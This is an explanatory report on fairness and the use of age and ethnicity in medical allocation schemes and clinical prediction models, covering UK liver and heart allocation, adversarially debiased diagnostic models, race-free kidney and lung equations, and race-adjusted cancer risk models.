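According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the scheme was meant to gain more years of life from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list. Before adopting it, the designers simulated allocation by need, by expected outcome and by benefit. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that the benefit model reduced deaths on the list and gained the most years of life.

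The best argument for the scheme is that fewer patients died on the list, including younger patients, who were waiting longer. In the table, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant was lower in 2018/19 than in 2016/17 in every age group, and survival after transplant did not get worse. By 2023/24, though, most of the improvement for people under 50 had gone, while patients over 60 had kept theirs.

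agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times* reported in 2023 that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than people over 60. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it had to make tough choices to save as many lives as possible.

Counts of deaths on the waiting list don't measure what patients go through during the extra months of waiting. The joint statement from the patient organisations includes an account by someone who waited more than three years, had to stop working in the second year, and received a liver at 39. Another patient, who had a transplant at 27, had planned suicide while waiting. The organisations asked NHS Blood and Transplant to take quality of life into account, review the weight given to age, consider benefit beyond five years, and publish the calculation in a form that patients could follow.

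A formal review of the scheme largely agreed with them. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to a draft of the review from September 2025, lists the review's main recommendations. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease that doctors often diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties. The review recommended that the revised scheme not use age as an unadjusted variable. It proposed a score based on need that would include quality of life and further clinical factors alongside UKELD, and give extra points for certain diagnoses. It also proposed a score calculator and an appeals process.

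Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reports that statisticians were already working out the effects of the recommendations, which are hard to predict. If older patients die sooner, a needs-based score that measures need by the risk of death will still put many of them first. Leaving age out of the formula would not change that where other variables, such as kidney function, carry some of the same information. PSC Support also complains that earlier changes to the scheme, which NHS Blood and Transplant's advisers had agreed, had gone unimplemented for more than five years.

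A longer horizon would make a large difference. In *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation*, Alim, Lawendy and colleagues (2026) used American records of 82,514 people who had a transplant and 19,256 who did not. They matched 18,898 pairs on age, sex, severity and other factors, and compared average survival over 16 years.

| Age | With a transplant | Without | Years gained |
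|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 12.57 | 7.64 | 4.93 |
| 30–49 | 12.24 | 5.81 | 6.43 |
| 50–69 | 11.11 | 4.81 | 6.30 |
| 70 and over | 6.49 | 2.82 | 3.67 |

Over this horizon, people aged 30–49 and 50–69 gain about the same, so the older group's twofold advantage disappears. The youngest group gains less than either, partly because its members live longer without a transplant and partly because 16 years is still a short horizon for a 25-year-old. These figures probably overstate the benefit of transplantation, since Alim and colleagues excluded anyone who died within a year of the operation. The matched patients were also less ill than most liver recipients in the United States. The comparison is good evidence that the horizon matters, but it does not replace the British estimates.

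### Need, years gained and a full lifespan

The dispute stems from different ideas about what patients of different ages owe one another. Suppose a hospital has one liver and three patients, and knows exactly how long each would live.

| Patient | Survival without the liver | Survival with it | Years gained | Gained within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 25, with a second serious illness | 2 years | 10 years | 8 | 3 |
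| Aged 45 | 1.5 years | 21.5 years | 20 | 3.5 |
| Aged 66 | 0.5 years | 8.5 years | 8 | 4.5 |

Allocating by **need** favours the 66-year-old, who will die first. Most countries use some version of this rule for livers. *Liver transplantation in elderly patients* calls "sickest first" the most reasonable approach where organs are very scarce, but warns that it can waste livers on people too ill to survive the operation unless doctors set an upper limit on severity. The rule needs only a short-term prediction, which is easier to make and check than a long-term one.

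**Years gained** favours the 45-year-old. If the aim is to do as much good as possible with each liver, it is hard to justify saving someone else who would gain 12 fewer years. But the hospital has to predict survival decades ahead. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* argues that doctors can predict survival after transplant accurately, but accepts that there is no consensus on whether benefit should count at all, and that some people are uncomfortable about basing treatment on a forecast. Counting years also disadvantages people whose life expectancy is already short, including those who are ill because they are poor.

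**An equal chance of a full lifespan** favours the 25-year-old, who would otherwise die at 27. Under this principle, which philosophers and health economists call the "fair innings" argument, everyone has a claim to a normal lifespan, and someone who has already had most of one has a weaker claim to more. It explains why many people find a death at 27 more unjust than a death at 66, even when treatment would add the same number of years. But it counts a person's age against them directly, however ill they are, and somebody has to decide how long a full innings is. It also ignores people's past quality of life, so a 60-year-old who has been ill since childhood counts as having had 60 good years.

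Ranking patients by the five-year score favors the 66-year-old, as ranking by need does, even though the scheme's stated aim was to gain years of life. Developers often shorten a time horizon for technical reasons, and they should check whether doing so changes which patient is chosen.

No fairness constraint can settle this disagreement, because the three ideas differ on what should be equal. None of them implies that every age group should have the same chance of treatment, so a team that constrains a model to produce that result has rejected all three.

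### Children and adult hearts

Hearts are an easier case. Until now, the UK has put children behind adults for hearts from donors aged 16 or over. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Fixed-term working group to review the allocation policy of donor hearts* (2025) explains that, under the old order, hearts from brain-dead donors went first to adults in the two most urgent categories, then to urgent children and small adults. Among people listed urgently between April 2018 and March 2023, 19% of children had died by one year, compared with 12% of adults.

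On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that it would reverse this priority from the following week. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that urgently ill children had waited up to five times as long as urgently ill adults, and that the agency expects the change to increase heart transplants in children by a third. Adult hearts fit only older children and teenagers, but the working group hoped the change would leave more small hearts for younger children.

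All three ideas of fairness broadly support the change, because children were more likely to die, most have more years to gain, and they have had the least life so far. The ideas conflict again when an adult is in more immediate danger than a child. In 2025 the working group considered a sequence that would put urgent children ahead of "super-urgent" adults, and judged it unfair. It also believed that using age is lawful when clinically justified, consistent with the legal exceptions for age described earlier.

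The group also warned about side effects. One proposal, to merge the children's and adults' lists and rank patients by waiting time, would have ended the preference for nearby patients. Hearts would have travelled further and might have worked less well on arrival. A team that models a change in priority between age groups therefore has to include logistics, because the change may also affect how many transplants succeed.

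### Removing age from an X-ray model

Age affects who receives a scarce organ in liver allocation, whereas in diagnosis it is evidence about what is wrong with the patient, which a fairness constraint can remove. In *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Franco, Mahlow and colleagues (2026) studied models that detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays from the public CheXpert dataset. The condition was present in 28.5% of patients aged up to 40, 38.4% of those aged 41–60 and 45.6% of those over 60. The researchers regard much of this difference as real because heart disease, kidney disease and cancer can all cause effusions and become more common with age.

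A calculation shows how a model can become less accurate if it cannot use age. Suppose a faint shadow on the X-ray doubles the odds of an effusion at any age. For a patient of 35, the odds rise from 0.40 to 0.80, a probability of 44%. For a patient of 75, they rise from 0.84 to 1.68, or 63%. A model with no information about age starts from the overall rate of 40.7% and gives both patients 58%. It overstates the younger patient's risk by 14 percentage points and understates the older patient's by 5.

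Leaving age out of the inputs may not be enough to shift treatment between young and old, because a model can estimate age from the X-ray. Franco and colleagues therefore used adversarial training to keep the model from encoding the patient's age group. They warn that this may remove real medical information along with misleading shortcuts, since the method can't distinguish between them.

Their experiments do not clearly show that loss. They trained ordinary classifiers and simulated quantum classifiers. One ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 0.783 both with and without the adversary used to hide age. The most accurate model, a simulated quantum network with age hidden, reached 0.820. Hiding age was meant to produce equality between age groups, but the gap in this network's AUROC between them was wider than in the version without the adversary.

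These measures are also poor at detecting the harm. In the example of the shadow, a model without age makes the same kind of error for everyone in an age group, so it can still rank patients correctly within the group. Each group's AUROC could therefore stay the same even if the predicted risks were badly wrong. A calibration plot for each group would show the error.

Franco and colleagues add a useful safeguard against levelling down. They accept an intervention only if it narrows the gap between groups and lowers the overall AUROC by no more than 0.02. But their results on the X-rays varied by about 0.03 between training runs, so a model could pass or fail this test by luck. The limit also applies to all patients together, so one age group could do much worse without the model failing the test.

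The 28.5% and 45.6% come from people who had a chest X-ray at one hospital. If another hospital X-rays younger patients only when they are very ill, its rates by age could be quite different. Hospitals should check a model that relies on age against local rates before doctors use it. If the rates differ, that is a reason to recalibrate the model rather than remove age from its inputs.

### When to constrain a model by age

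The statin calculation in the previous section and the X-ray example are both reasons not to equalise error rates by age when the risk estimates are right. The case for a constraint is strongest when older patients' risk looks low because doctors have not investigated their symptoms.

Suppose 1,000 people in their fifties and 1,000 in their eighties see a doctor about breathlessness, and 20% of each group have heart failure. Doctors send all the younger patients for a heart scan. They put the older patients' breathlessness down to age and scan only half of them, more or less at random. The records show 200 cases in the younger group and 100 in the older. A model that has only these records and each patient's age will predict a risk of 20% for the younger patients and 10% for the older ones. If the clinic scans everybody with a predicted risk of at least 15%, it will scan all the younger patients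 and none of the older ones, half of whom would have been scanned before the model was used.

Comparing sensitivity would expose this, because it is 100% in the younger group and zero in the older, but comparing predicted with recorded risk would not, because the model matches the records exactly in both groups. Requiring equal sensitivity could therefore help, as the earlier result on randomly missed diagnoses suggests. To prevent levelling down, the team should set a minimum sensitivity for older patients and forbid any reduction for younger ones.

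Before doing so, the team needs evidence that doctors are missing diagnoses in older patients. It could scan 200 of the older patients whom doctors would normally send home. If about 40 have heart failure, the recorded rate is too low and the team can correct the model's risk estimates directly, which may make the constraint unnecessary. If only two or three do, the doctors were choosing well and the recorded rate was nearly right. Doctors can also miss diseases in young adults that they associate with old age, and a similar check would find those cases.

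Setting a minimum for each age group also requires the team to decide where each group begins and ends. The X-ray study put everyone over 60 in one group, and a model could meet the minimum for that group while missing most cases in people over 85. Narrower groups would show this but give less certain estimates. The team can plot sensitivity against age as a continuous curve, with its margin of error, to see where performance falls before setting the boundaries.

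## Ethnicity, equalised errors and race-free equations

The ethnicity box ticked on a hospital form may stand for ancestry, income, neighbourhood, language or how doctors have treated the patient in the past. Some developers have trained models to make equal errors across ethnic groups. Others have asked whether a medical formula should include ethnicity at all, and since 2020 American doctors have removed race from several formulas they use every day. The evidence from those formulas is better than the evidence from equalised-error models, because it covers real changes in who received a diagnosis or a kidney.

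### Training against an adversary

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, emergency departments had to choose a ward for each patient before the test result came back. In *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023) built a model that used routine blood tests and vital signs to estimate whether a patient was infected. Ethnicity was not an input, but they chose it as a protected attribute and tried to satisfy equalised odds across ethnic groups.

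They used adversarial training, as in the Stanford cardiovascular experiments. The predictor, a neural network, estimates the probability that a patient has COVID-19. A second network, the adversary, is trained to predict the patient's ethnicity from that estimate and the patient's true infection status. Suppose infected white patients typically score 90% and infected South Asian patients 60%. A score of 60% for an infected patient then suggests that the patient is South Asian. Training penalises the predictor when its scores reveal ethnicity in this way, so its scores for infected patients in different ethnic groups move closer together.

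The adversary needs the true infection status because equalised odds compares infected patients with other infected patients, and uninfected patients with other uninfected patients. If it had only the score, training would also penalise gaps caused by real differences in infection rates, and the result would be demographic parity.

The predictor's training minimises a combined loss:

L = L_P − α × L_A

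L_P measures the predictor's errors, L_A measures the adversary's, and α sets the weight on L_A. Because of the minus sign, a higher adversary loss lowers the total that training minimises. Suppose one version of the predictor has a loss of 0.30 and leaves the adversary with 0.50, while a slightly less accurate version has a loss of 0.32 and leaves the adversary with 0.65. If α is zero, training favours the more accurate version. If α is 0.2, the totals are 0.20 and 0.19, so training favours the less accurate one. Yang and colleagues also added the term L_P / L_A, which is large early in training and then shrinks, to push the predictor in the right direction from the start.

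### A handful of patients in each group

The researchers trained the model on 701 Oxford hospital patients with confirmed infections from the first wave. They matched each one with 20 patients of about the same age who had come to hospital before the pandemic. They then tested the model on later patients at Oxford and on patients at three other groups of English hospitals. In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation across ethnic groups, first for a plain network and then for one trained with the adversary.

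| Hospitals | Patients (infected) | Spread in sensitivity | Spread in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 22,857 (2,012) | 0.0387 → 0.0224 | 0.0574 → 0.0539 |
| Portsmouth | 37,896 (2,005) | 0.0490 → 0.0480 | 0.0361 → 0.0361 |
| Birmingham | 10,293 (439) | 0.0985 → 0.0975 | 0.0510 → 0.0387 |
| Bedfordshire | 1,177 (144) | 0.0964 → 0.0954 | 0.1039 → 0.0970 |

With the adversary, the spread in sensitivity fell by more than two-fifths at Oxford but by a negligible 0.001 at the other three sites. The AUROC changed little. It rose slightly at Oxford, stayed the same in Bedfordshire, and fell by 0.003 to 0.010 at the other two sites.

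Yang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training "demonstrably improved outcome fairness". This claim is too strong for three of the four sites, and even the Oxford result is fragile. The spread gives every ethnic group the same weight, however small. Only 51 of the Oxford test patients were Chinese, and if they were infected at the hospital's average rate, four or five had COVID-19. One more missed case would lower that group's sensitivity by 20 percentage points or more, which could erase the improvement. They report no margin of error for the spread.

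The training data were just as thin. The 701 infected patients included 25 Black and 22 South Asian people. Another 174, about a quarter, were recorded as "not stated", "mixed" or "other", the last of which included the Chinese patients. The researchers kept these categories because they needed the cases, but acknowledge that this may have weakened the adversary. Equal treatment of the "not stated" group has no obvious benefit, and in the Stanford experiments most of the constraint's effect fell on a similar category. White patients also made up over 80% of the pre-pandemic group, so an adversary could do well by predicting "white" for nearly everyone and learning little about other groups.

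Matching by age was a second decision about a patient characteristic, though nobody presented it as one. The infected patients had a median age of 72, compared with 60 for the pre-pandemic patients. Matching removed that difference, so the model could not learn to treat signs of old age in the blood tests as signs of infection. A team that matches its training data by age should check the model's sensitivity by age as well as by ethnicity.

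### More equal errors and more false alarms

In Yang, Soltan and colleagues (2023), *Algorithmic fairness and bias mitigation for clinical machine learning*, the team tried reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The program received a reward for each patient it classified correctly, and the reward was larger for patients whose ethnicity was rarer in the training data. If there were nine white patients for every South Asian patient, correctly classifying a South Asian patient would earn nine times the reward for a white patient. This time the researchers excluded patients with ambiguous ethnicity, which left 18,687 people for training and validation.

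The next table gives the results at Portsmouth. Specificity is the share of uninfected patients whom the model classifies as uninfected, or one minus the false positive rate.

| Model | Spread in sensitivity | Spread in false positive rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.066 | 0.028 | 0.890 | 0.631 |
| Adversarial training | 0.050 | 0.014 | 0.879 | 0.595 |
| Reinforcement learning, ordinary rewards | 0.048 | 0.031 | 0.872 | 0.518 |
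| Reinforcement learning, larger rewards for rare groups | 0.047 | 0.037 | 0.876 | 0.512 |

The version with larger rewards for rare groups raised 119 more false alarms per 1,000 uninfected patients than the plain network and caught a slightly smaller share of infections. False alarms send patients, including those from minority groups, to an area for suspected cases and lead to more tests. False positive rates also varied more between groups than with the plain network, so any gain in fairness would have been limited to true positive rates, which are only half of equalised odds.

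The fairness objective explains at most part of the loss in performance. At Portsmouth, reinforcement learning with ordinary rewards already had a specificity of 0.518 and a spread in sensitivity of 0.048, so the special rewards changed almost nothing. At Birmingham, they cut the spread in sensitivity from 0.155 to 0.057 and raised specificity from 0.538 to 0.574. But the plain network there had a spread of 0.069 and a specificity of 0.667, so the rewards mostly repaired a problem that the switch to reinforcement learning had created. A team that tests a fairness method should compare it both with the same method without the fairness part and with the best ordinary model, because either comparison alone would be misleading here.

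The groups were again tiny. Portsmouth had 42 Chinese, 170 South Asian and 187 Black patients, which at the hospital's average infection rate means about two, nine and ten infections. In Bedfordshire, the adversarial model's spread in sensitivity was below 0.001, close to perfect equality, but this must be at least partly luck because the sample had only 36 Black patients.

Yang and colleagues also tested the method on American intensive-care records, with far more training data, in a model that predicts patients' discharge status. Reinforcement learning with special rewards barely changed the spread in sensitivity across ethnic groups (0.032, against 0.033 for the plain network) and lowered specificity from 0.600 to 0.539. It narrowed the spread in false positive rates from 0.037 to 0.022. An ordinary decision-tree method achieved the same 0.022 spread with a higher specificity of 0.674,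 but its sensitivity varied more between groups.

### Hospitals as groups

In both papers the researchers repeated the exercise with the hospital as the protected attribute. Hospitals use different blood analysers and record results in different ways. When the researchers plotted the infected patients by the similarity of their data, some of the Oxford patients formed a separate cluster. A model could learn the quirks of Oxford's machines and do badly elsewhere, which would be unfair to patients in Bedfordshire.

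With training data from all four sites, adversarial training reduced the spread in sensitivity between hospitals from 0.0200 to 0.0173, with little change in AUROC (0.905 to 0.902). Reinforcement learning reduced the spread from 0.022 in a plain network to 0.010, but again lowered specificity, from 0.676 to 0.622.

Equal errors are easier to justify across hospitals than across ethnic groups, since a doctor learns nothing about a patient from a difference between two blood analysers. Unequal errors between hospitals are also simpler to correct. Yang and colleagues suggest setting the threshold separately at each hospital when the model is installed. A hospital can do this without sorting its patients by ethnicity, though hospital and ethnicity are correlated. About 13% of the Birmingham patients were South Asian, compared with less than 1% at Portsmouth, so a change that improves the model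 for Birmingham will reach many more South Asian patients than one that improves it for Portsmouth.

Yang and colleagues say they don't know what the right target is for ethnicity. They contrast medicine with predicting whether an offender will commit another crime, where they think ethnicity clearly should not determine the answer. They aimed only to prevent the poor performance for minorities that results from having so few of them in the data. Collecting more records from those patients would serve that aim more directly than training with an adversary.

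### Kidney function and the number 20

One input to the adversarial model was eGFR, an estimate of how much blood the kidneys filter each minute. Laboratories calculate it from creatinine, age and sex, and until recently many also used race. A fairness constraint on a new model does not remove a race adjustment already built into one of its inputs.

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race. *From Recommendation to Reality* (Vyas and Levy, 2026) counts at least eight algorithms that their developers have revised to remove race since 2020. The kidney equation matters most for this report because researchers have followed its effects through to surgery.

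A widely used equation from 2009 multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients, because Black participants in the underlying studies had better measured kidney function than others with the same creatinine. The 2021 version has no such term. Here is what the two equations give for a 50-year-old man:

| Creatinine (mg/dL) | 2009 equation, not Black | 2009 equation, Black | 2021 equation, everybody |
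|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 19.2 | 22.3 | 20.4 |
| 3.6 | 18.6 | 21.5 | 19.7 |

According to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, people in the United States can begin to build up waiting time for a transplant once their estimated kidney function falls to 20, even if they are not yet on dialysis. Waiting time largely determines who gets the next kidney from a deceased donor. Under the 2009 equation, a white man with a creatinine of 3.6 qualified and a Black man with the same blood test did not. The 2021 equation lowered Black patients' estimates, so both now qualify. But it also slightly raised everybody else's, so some white and Asian patients now have to wait until their kidneys get a little worse. For example, a white man with a creatinine of 3.5 qualified under the old equation, with an estimate of 19.2, but does not under the new one, which puts him at 20.4.

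### Giving back the waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets American transplant rules, barred race from these estimates on 27 July 2022, according to an OPTN policy paper. The rule did not help Black patients already on the list, whose waiting time had started late. A further policy therefore required hospitals to use old blood tests to find the date when each Black candidate would have qualified without the race term, and to backdate their waiting time. It took effect on 5 January 2023, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. Good Morning America reported that one patient, Evans, had his or her start date moved from April 2019 to 2015.

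Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* reports that more than 21,000 candidates received waiting-time credit, averaging 1.7 years. It describes a study of transplants between January 2022 and June 2025 that linked the policy to 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. The study was quasi-experimental, comparing rates before and after the change, and included 181,314 candidates (HealthDay, 2026). Other things also changed over those years, but the policy should have increased transplants among Black candidates, and the increase appeared both in patients who joined the list before starting dialysis and in those who joined afterwards.

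Kidneys from deceased donors are scarce, so moving some people up the list moves others down. ConsultantLive reports that the same study found no significant change in deceased-donor transplants for candidates who were not Black. Some candidates may still have lost, because a loss spread over the roughly 160,000 who gained no time would be hard to detect. The strongest defence of the policy is that the people who moved down had been ahead only because of the old equation.

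Many Black patients gained no waiting time from the policy. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes a transplant centre with 274 eligible patients. The centre backdated the waiting time of 109 patients by an average of 2.7 years, and by 21 years in one case. Another 104, or 38%, did not have the laboratory records that the policy required. The rest had already left the list, received a transplant or died. Patients who gained no time were more likely to have only recent blood tests from their dialysis sessions.

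National figures are consistent with this. Glasgow (2026), in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List*, reports Jesse Schold's finding that 32% of Black candidates' listings received extra time in the first year, with the share varying between centres. Schold suggests that people with better access to care probably had more old test results. If so, patients with the worst access would have been the least able to prove how much waiting time they had lost because of the equation.

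The history of this policy also shows why a hospital that uses a race-free formula still needs to record race. OPTN could compensate Black candidates only because it knew which candidates were Black, and researchers needed the same data to find out whether the policy had worked.

### What the race-free kidney equation leaves open

Fairer access to the waiting list and an accurate estimate of kidney function are separate aims. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which equations without race underestimated kidney function in Black people more than in white people. An underestimate brings a patient closer to a transplant, but it can also lead a doctor to reduce the dose of a drug that the kidneys clear, or to avoid the drug altogether, which may harm the same patient.

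Adding cystatin C, a second blood marker, generally gives a more accurate estimate of kidney function without using race. But according to UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing 'race adjustment' may improve kidney transplant odds*, Elaine Ku and colleagues found that the equation with both markers still left racial differences in waiting time before dialysis. The race-free equation with creatinine alone may reduce those differences most, though Ku wants confirmation in other patients. Her earlier work suggested registering Black patients for the transplant list at a slightly higher level of kidney function, since other research suggests that their disease progresses faster and that doctors refer them later. That would deliberately reintroduce race, but in the rule for joining the list instead of the estimate of kidney function.

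A patient's eGFR also depends on where their blood is tested. McGovern reported in *From Equation to Equity* (October 2026) that American health systems had adopted the 2021 equation unevenly. A model that takes data from several hospitals may therefore receive two different quantities labelled eGFR, and its developers should recalculate the value from creatinine if they can.

### Normal lungs

Lung tests compare the amount of air a person can blow out with the amount expected from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. Older equations for the expected amount also used race, and gave lower values for Black people. Suppose the lower limit of normal for a Black man is 3.0 litres with the older equations and 3.4 litres with the newer ones, which don't use race. If he blows out 3.2 litres, his result is normal with the older equations but too low with the newer ones.

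In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single set of equations, GLI Global, for patients of every race. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* applied them to Black and white people who had already had lung tests. The number of Black people with restriction, a pattern in which the lungs hold too little air, rose by nearly 40%. More than 10% of the Black people in the study were newly classified as having restriction, and the severity increased in more than 20%.

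At a clinic serving mostly poorer patients, *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* found fewer normal results among Black patients and more among white and Hispanic patients. The results shifted in both directions because GLI Global is a weighted average of the older race-specific equations, as *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* points out, so it raises the expected volume for some groups and lowers it for others. GLI Global is "neutral" in that nobody has to choose an equation by looking at the patient, as technicians at the clinic had sometimes done when they filled in a patient's race.

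Predicting patients' outcomes is a better test of an equation than counting new diagnoses, which can't show which equation is right. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites evidence that adjusting for race did not improve the prediction of clinical events or of complications after surgery, and that low lung function carries a similar risk of death whatever the patient's race. The adjustment may also have led doctors to miss emphysema in Black patients. Genetic ancestry contributes to differences in lung function, according to the paediatric review, but race is a poor proxy for it, and the environment also matters.

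A new finding of disease can lead to treatment or a disability payment, but it is not always good for the patient. Surgeons also use lung function to judge whether a patient could manage with part of a lung removed, so a lower reading could keep someone from having an operation for lung cancer.

Vyas and Levy warn that making the change is harder than replacing an online calculator, because laboratories have to pay to modernise. A hospital may be part-way through that work when a team collects its data.

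### Heart risk, where race raised the score

Kidney and lung equations made Black patients look healthier, but the older American calculator for heart attacks and strokes did the reverse. KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* notes that the calculator gave Black patients a higher ten-year risk than other patients with the same risk factors, which could lead doctors to prescribe them statins disproportionately. The newer calculator, PREVENT, doesn't use race.

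Removing race from the equation should therefore reduce treatment for Black patients, if nothing else changes. Whether that is a loss depends on whether the old score was well calibrated for them or overestimated their risk. PREVENT was also fitted to newer data and added kidney function as an input, so a change in who gets statins would not measure the effect of removing race alone. In Britain, QRISK3 still includes ethnicity.

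### When race makes up for poor records

Some of the best evidence for keeping race as an input concerns gaps in medical records. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) examines family history of bowel cancer, which doctors use to decide who needs early screening. This history may be missing from a patient's record because the clinician didn't ask about it or the patient didn't know it.

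Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, 200 of whom have an affected relative. Their risk of cancer is 5%, and everybody else's is 1%. The records list every affected relative in group A but only half of those in group B. Among people with no recorded family history, the risk is then:

Group A: (800 × 1%) / 800 = 1.0%

Group B: (800 × 1% + 100 × 5%) / 900 = 1.4%

A model that ignores the group predicts a risk of about 1.2% for both sets of people, which is too high for A and too low for B. If it has the group as an input, it can learn that a blank is weaker evidence of low risk in group B, even though the groups do not differ biologically.

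Zink and colleagues tested this with 77,836 adults from the south-eastern United States, 69% of them Black. Fewer Black than white participants reported an affected relative (5.9% against 8.4%), and more answered "don't know" (7.2% against 4.4%), although cancer was slightly more common among Black participants. A reported family history was associated with 1.80 times the odds of cancer within ten years for white participants, but only 1.02 times the odds for Black participants, which is essentially no association.

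The researchers compared a model without race against one that included race and allowed the effect of family history on predicted risk to vary by race. The model without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants, while the model with race was better calibrated for both groups. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half with the highest predicted risk under the model without race, and 74.4% under the model with race. If a clinic had screened only that half, using the model without race would have left some Black patients untested who would have been screened under the other model.

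The explanation is less certain than the result. If family history truly multiplied the odds by 1.80 in both groups, unrecorded family history alone could lower the recorded figure for Black participants to 1.02 only if nearly all of those without a recorded history had an affected relative. Other reporting errors, differences in screening, or chance must have contributed. The race-adjusted model also gave Black participants without a known family history 1.38 times the odds of white ones, which by itself would move many of them into the high-risk half. Zink and colleagues found similar results after adjusting for education, income and insurance, and they agree that several causes probably contributed. Race adjustment improved the ranking of patients very little, raising the AUROC for Black participants from 0.608 to 0.611.

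Race is also a crude stand-in for the quality of a record. A Black patient whose doctor took a careful family history would get the same correction as one who was never asked about it. The authors see the adjustment as a way to cope with today's data, and their real aim is better records.

### Who benefits when a cancer model includes race

Khor and colleagues predicted whether cancer would return in 4,230 patients in southern California who had had surgery for bowel cancer. Within three years it returned in 9.5% of white patients, 13.8% of Black patients, 13.0% of Hispanic patients and 12.5% of Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. The researchers compared a model without race and ethnicity with one that included them. Patients with a predicted risk of 5% or more would get intensive follow-up. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for the model without race and ethnicity,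 and the second is for the model with them. Net benefit is shown as a percentage of the highest possible score.

| Group | Recurrences missed | False positive rate | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% → 7.9% | 69.1% → 64.1% | 62.7 → 60.4 |
| Black | 8.3% → 7.0% | 65.0% → 74.9% | 72.5 → 70.9 |
| Hispanic | 12.0% → 9.2% | 70.0% → 75.7% | 65.2 → 66.2 |
| Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 10.0% → 1.6% | 64.4% → 81.9% | 65.7 → 67.5 |

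Without race, the model missed a larger share of recurrences in every minority group than among white patients. Including race reduced that share in all three minority groups. It also improved calibration for Black patients, for whom the model without race had overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones. Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race may lead to worse care for minority patients.

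Their net benefit figures are less one-sided. Among the 554 Black patients, about 76 of whom had a recurrence, including race would have caught roughly one more recurrence and given about 47 more people unnecessary intensive follow-up. At a 5% threshold, 19 unnecessary follow-ups cancel out one useful one, so including race slightly lowers net benefit for Black patients. It does the same for White patients, with about ten more missed recurrences, but raises net benefit for Hispanic and Asian patients. However, following up every Hispanic patient would have given a net benefit of 67.5, higher than either model, which suggests that the threshold or the model was wrong for them.

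The researchers also tried more elaborate uses of race, letting the effect of every risk factor vary by group or training a separate model for each group. Both lowered the AUROC for all groups, most of all for Hispanic and Asian patients. With only 490 people in the smallest group, the models had too little data to learn separate patterns.

### Asking only for information that helps

If a form asks patients for their race so that a model can use it, they can reasonably expect a better prediction in return. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, turn this expectation into a test with two conditions. Let R_g be the model's error rate in group g:

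R_g(model with the patient's own group) ≤ R_g(model without any group)

R_g(model with the patient's own group) ≤ R_g(model with any other group entered instead)

The group would do better by withholding the attribute if the first condition fails, and by misreporting it if the second fails. Checking both conditions requires only one extra model, trained without the attribute.

Giving a simple model more information can make its predictions worse for some people. In one of the paper's examples, 25 young men and 25 older women all have a disease, while 24 young women and 27 older men are all healthy. A model that knows neither age nor sex predicts that everybody is healthy, and makes 50 errors. A model that adds points for being young and points for being female finds all 50 sick people, but it also flags the young women, who get both. Errors fall from 50 to 24, but all 24 are young women whom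 the simpler model classified correctly, so the total alone would not show that predictions got worse for them.

Suriyakumar and colleagues ran the test on six clinical datasets. In four of them, using group attributes in the most common kind of model, a logistic regression that adds a fixed correction for each attribute, significantly raised the error rate for at least one group. No technique avoided the problem on every dataset.

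They then examined a model that predicts death among 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury, about half of whom died. Adding race and sex lowered the overall error rate by 1.4 percentage points, to 27.1%. The error rate fell by 8.1 points for white men but rose by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men in the "other" group. The model would have been more accurate for men in the "other" group if they had reported any race but their own.

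The simplest fix is to give those groups the prediction from the model without race. Separate models trained on each group's own data did far better still for Black patients, but the test set had only about 400 patients across six groups, so such large gains may not hold at another hospital. A model can also pass the test and still predict poorly. Black women gained 3.5 points from the use of race and sex, but the model was still wrong about 55.5% of them, which is worse than chance.

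The result also depends on the measure. In the bowel cancer study by Khor and colleagues, using race benefits Black patients when the measure is missed recurrences but harms them when it is net benefit. Suriyakumar and colleagues assume that people want the most accurate prediction, and note that this does not always hold. For example, somebody waiting for a kidney has good reason to prefer a slightly low estimate of their kidney function.

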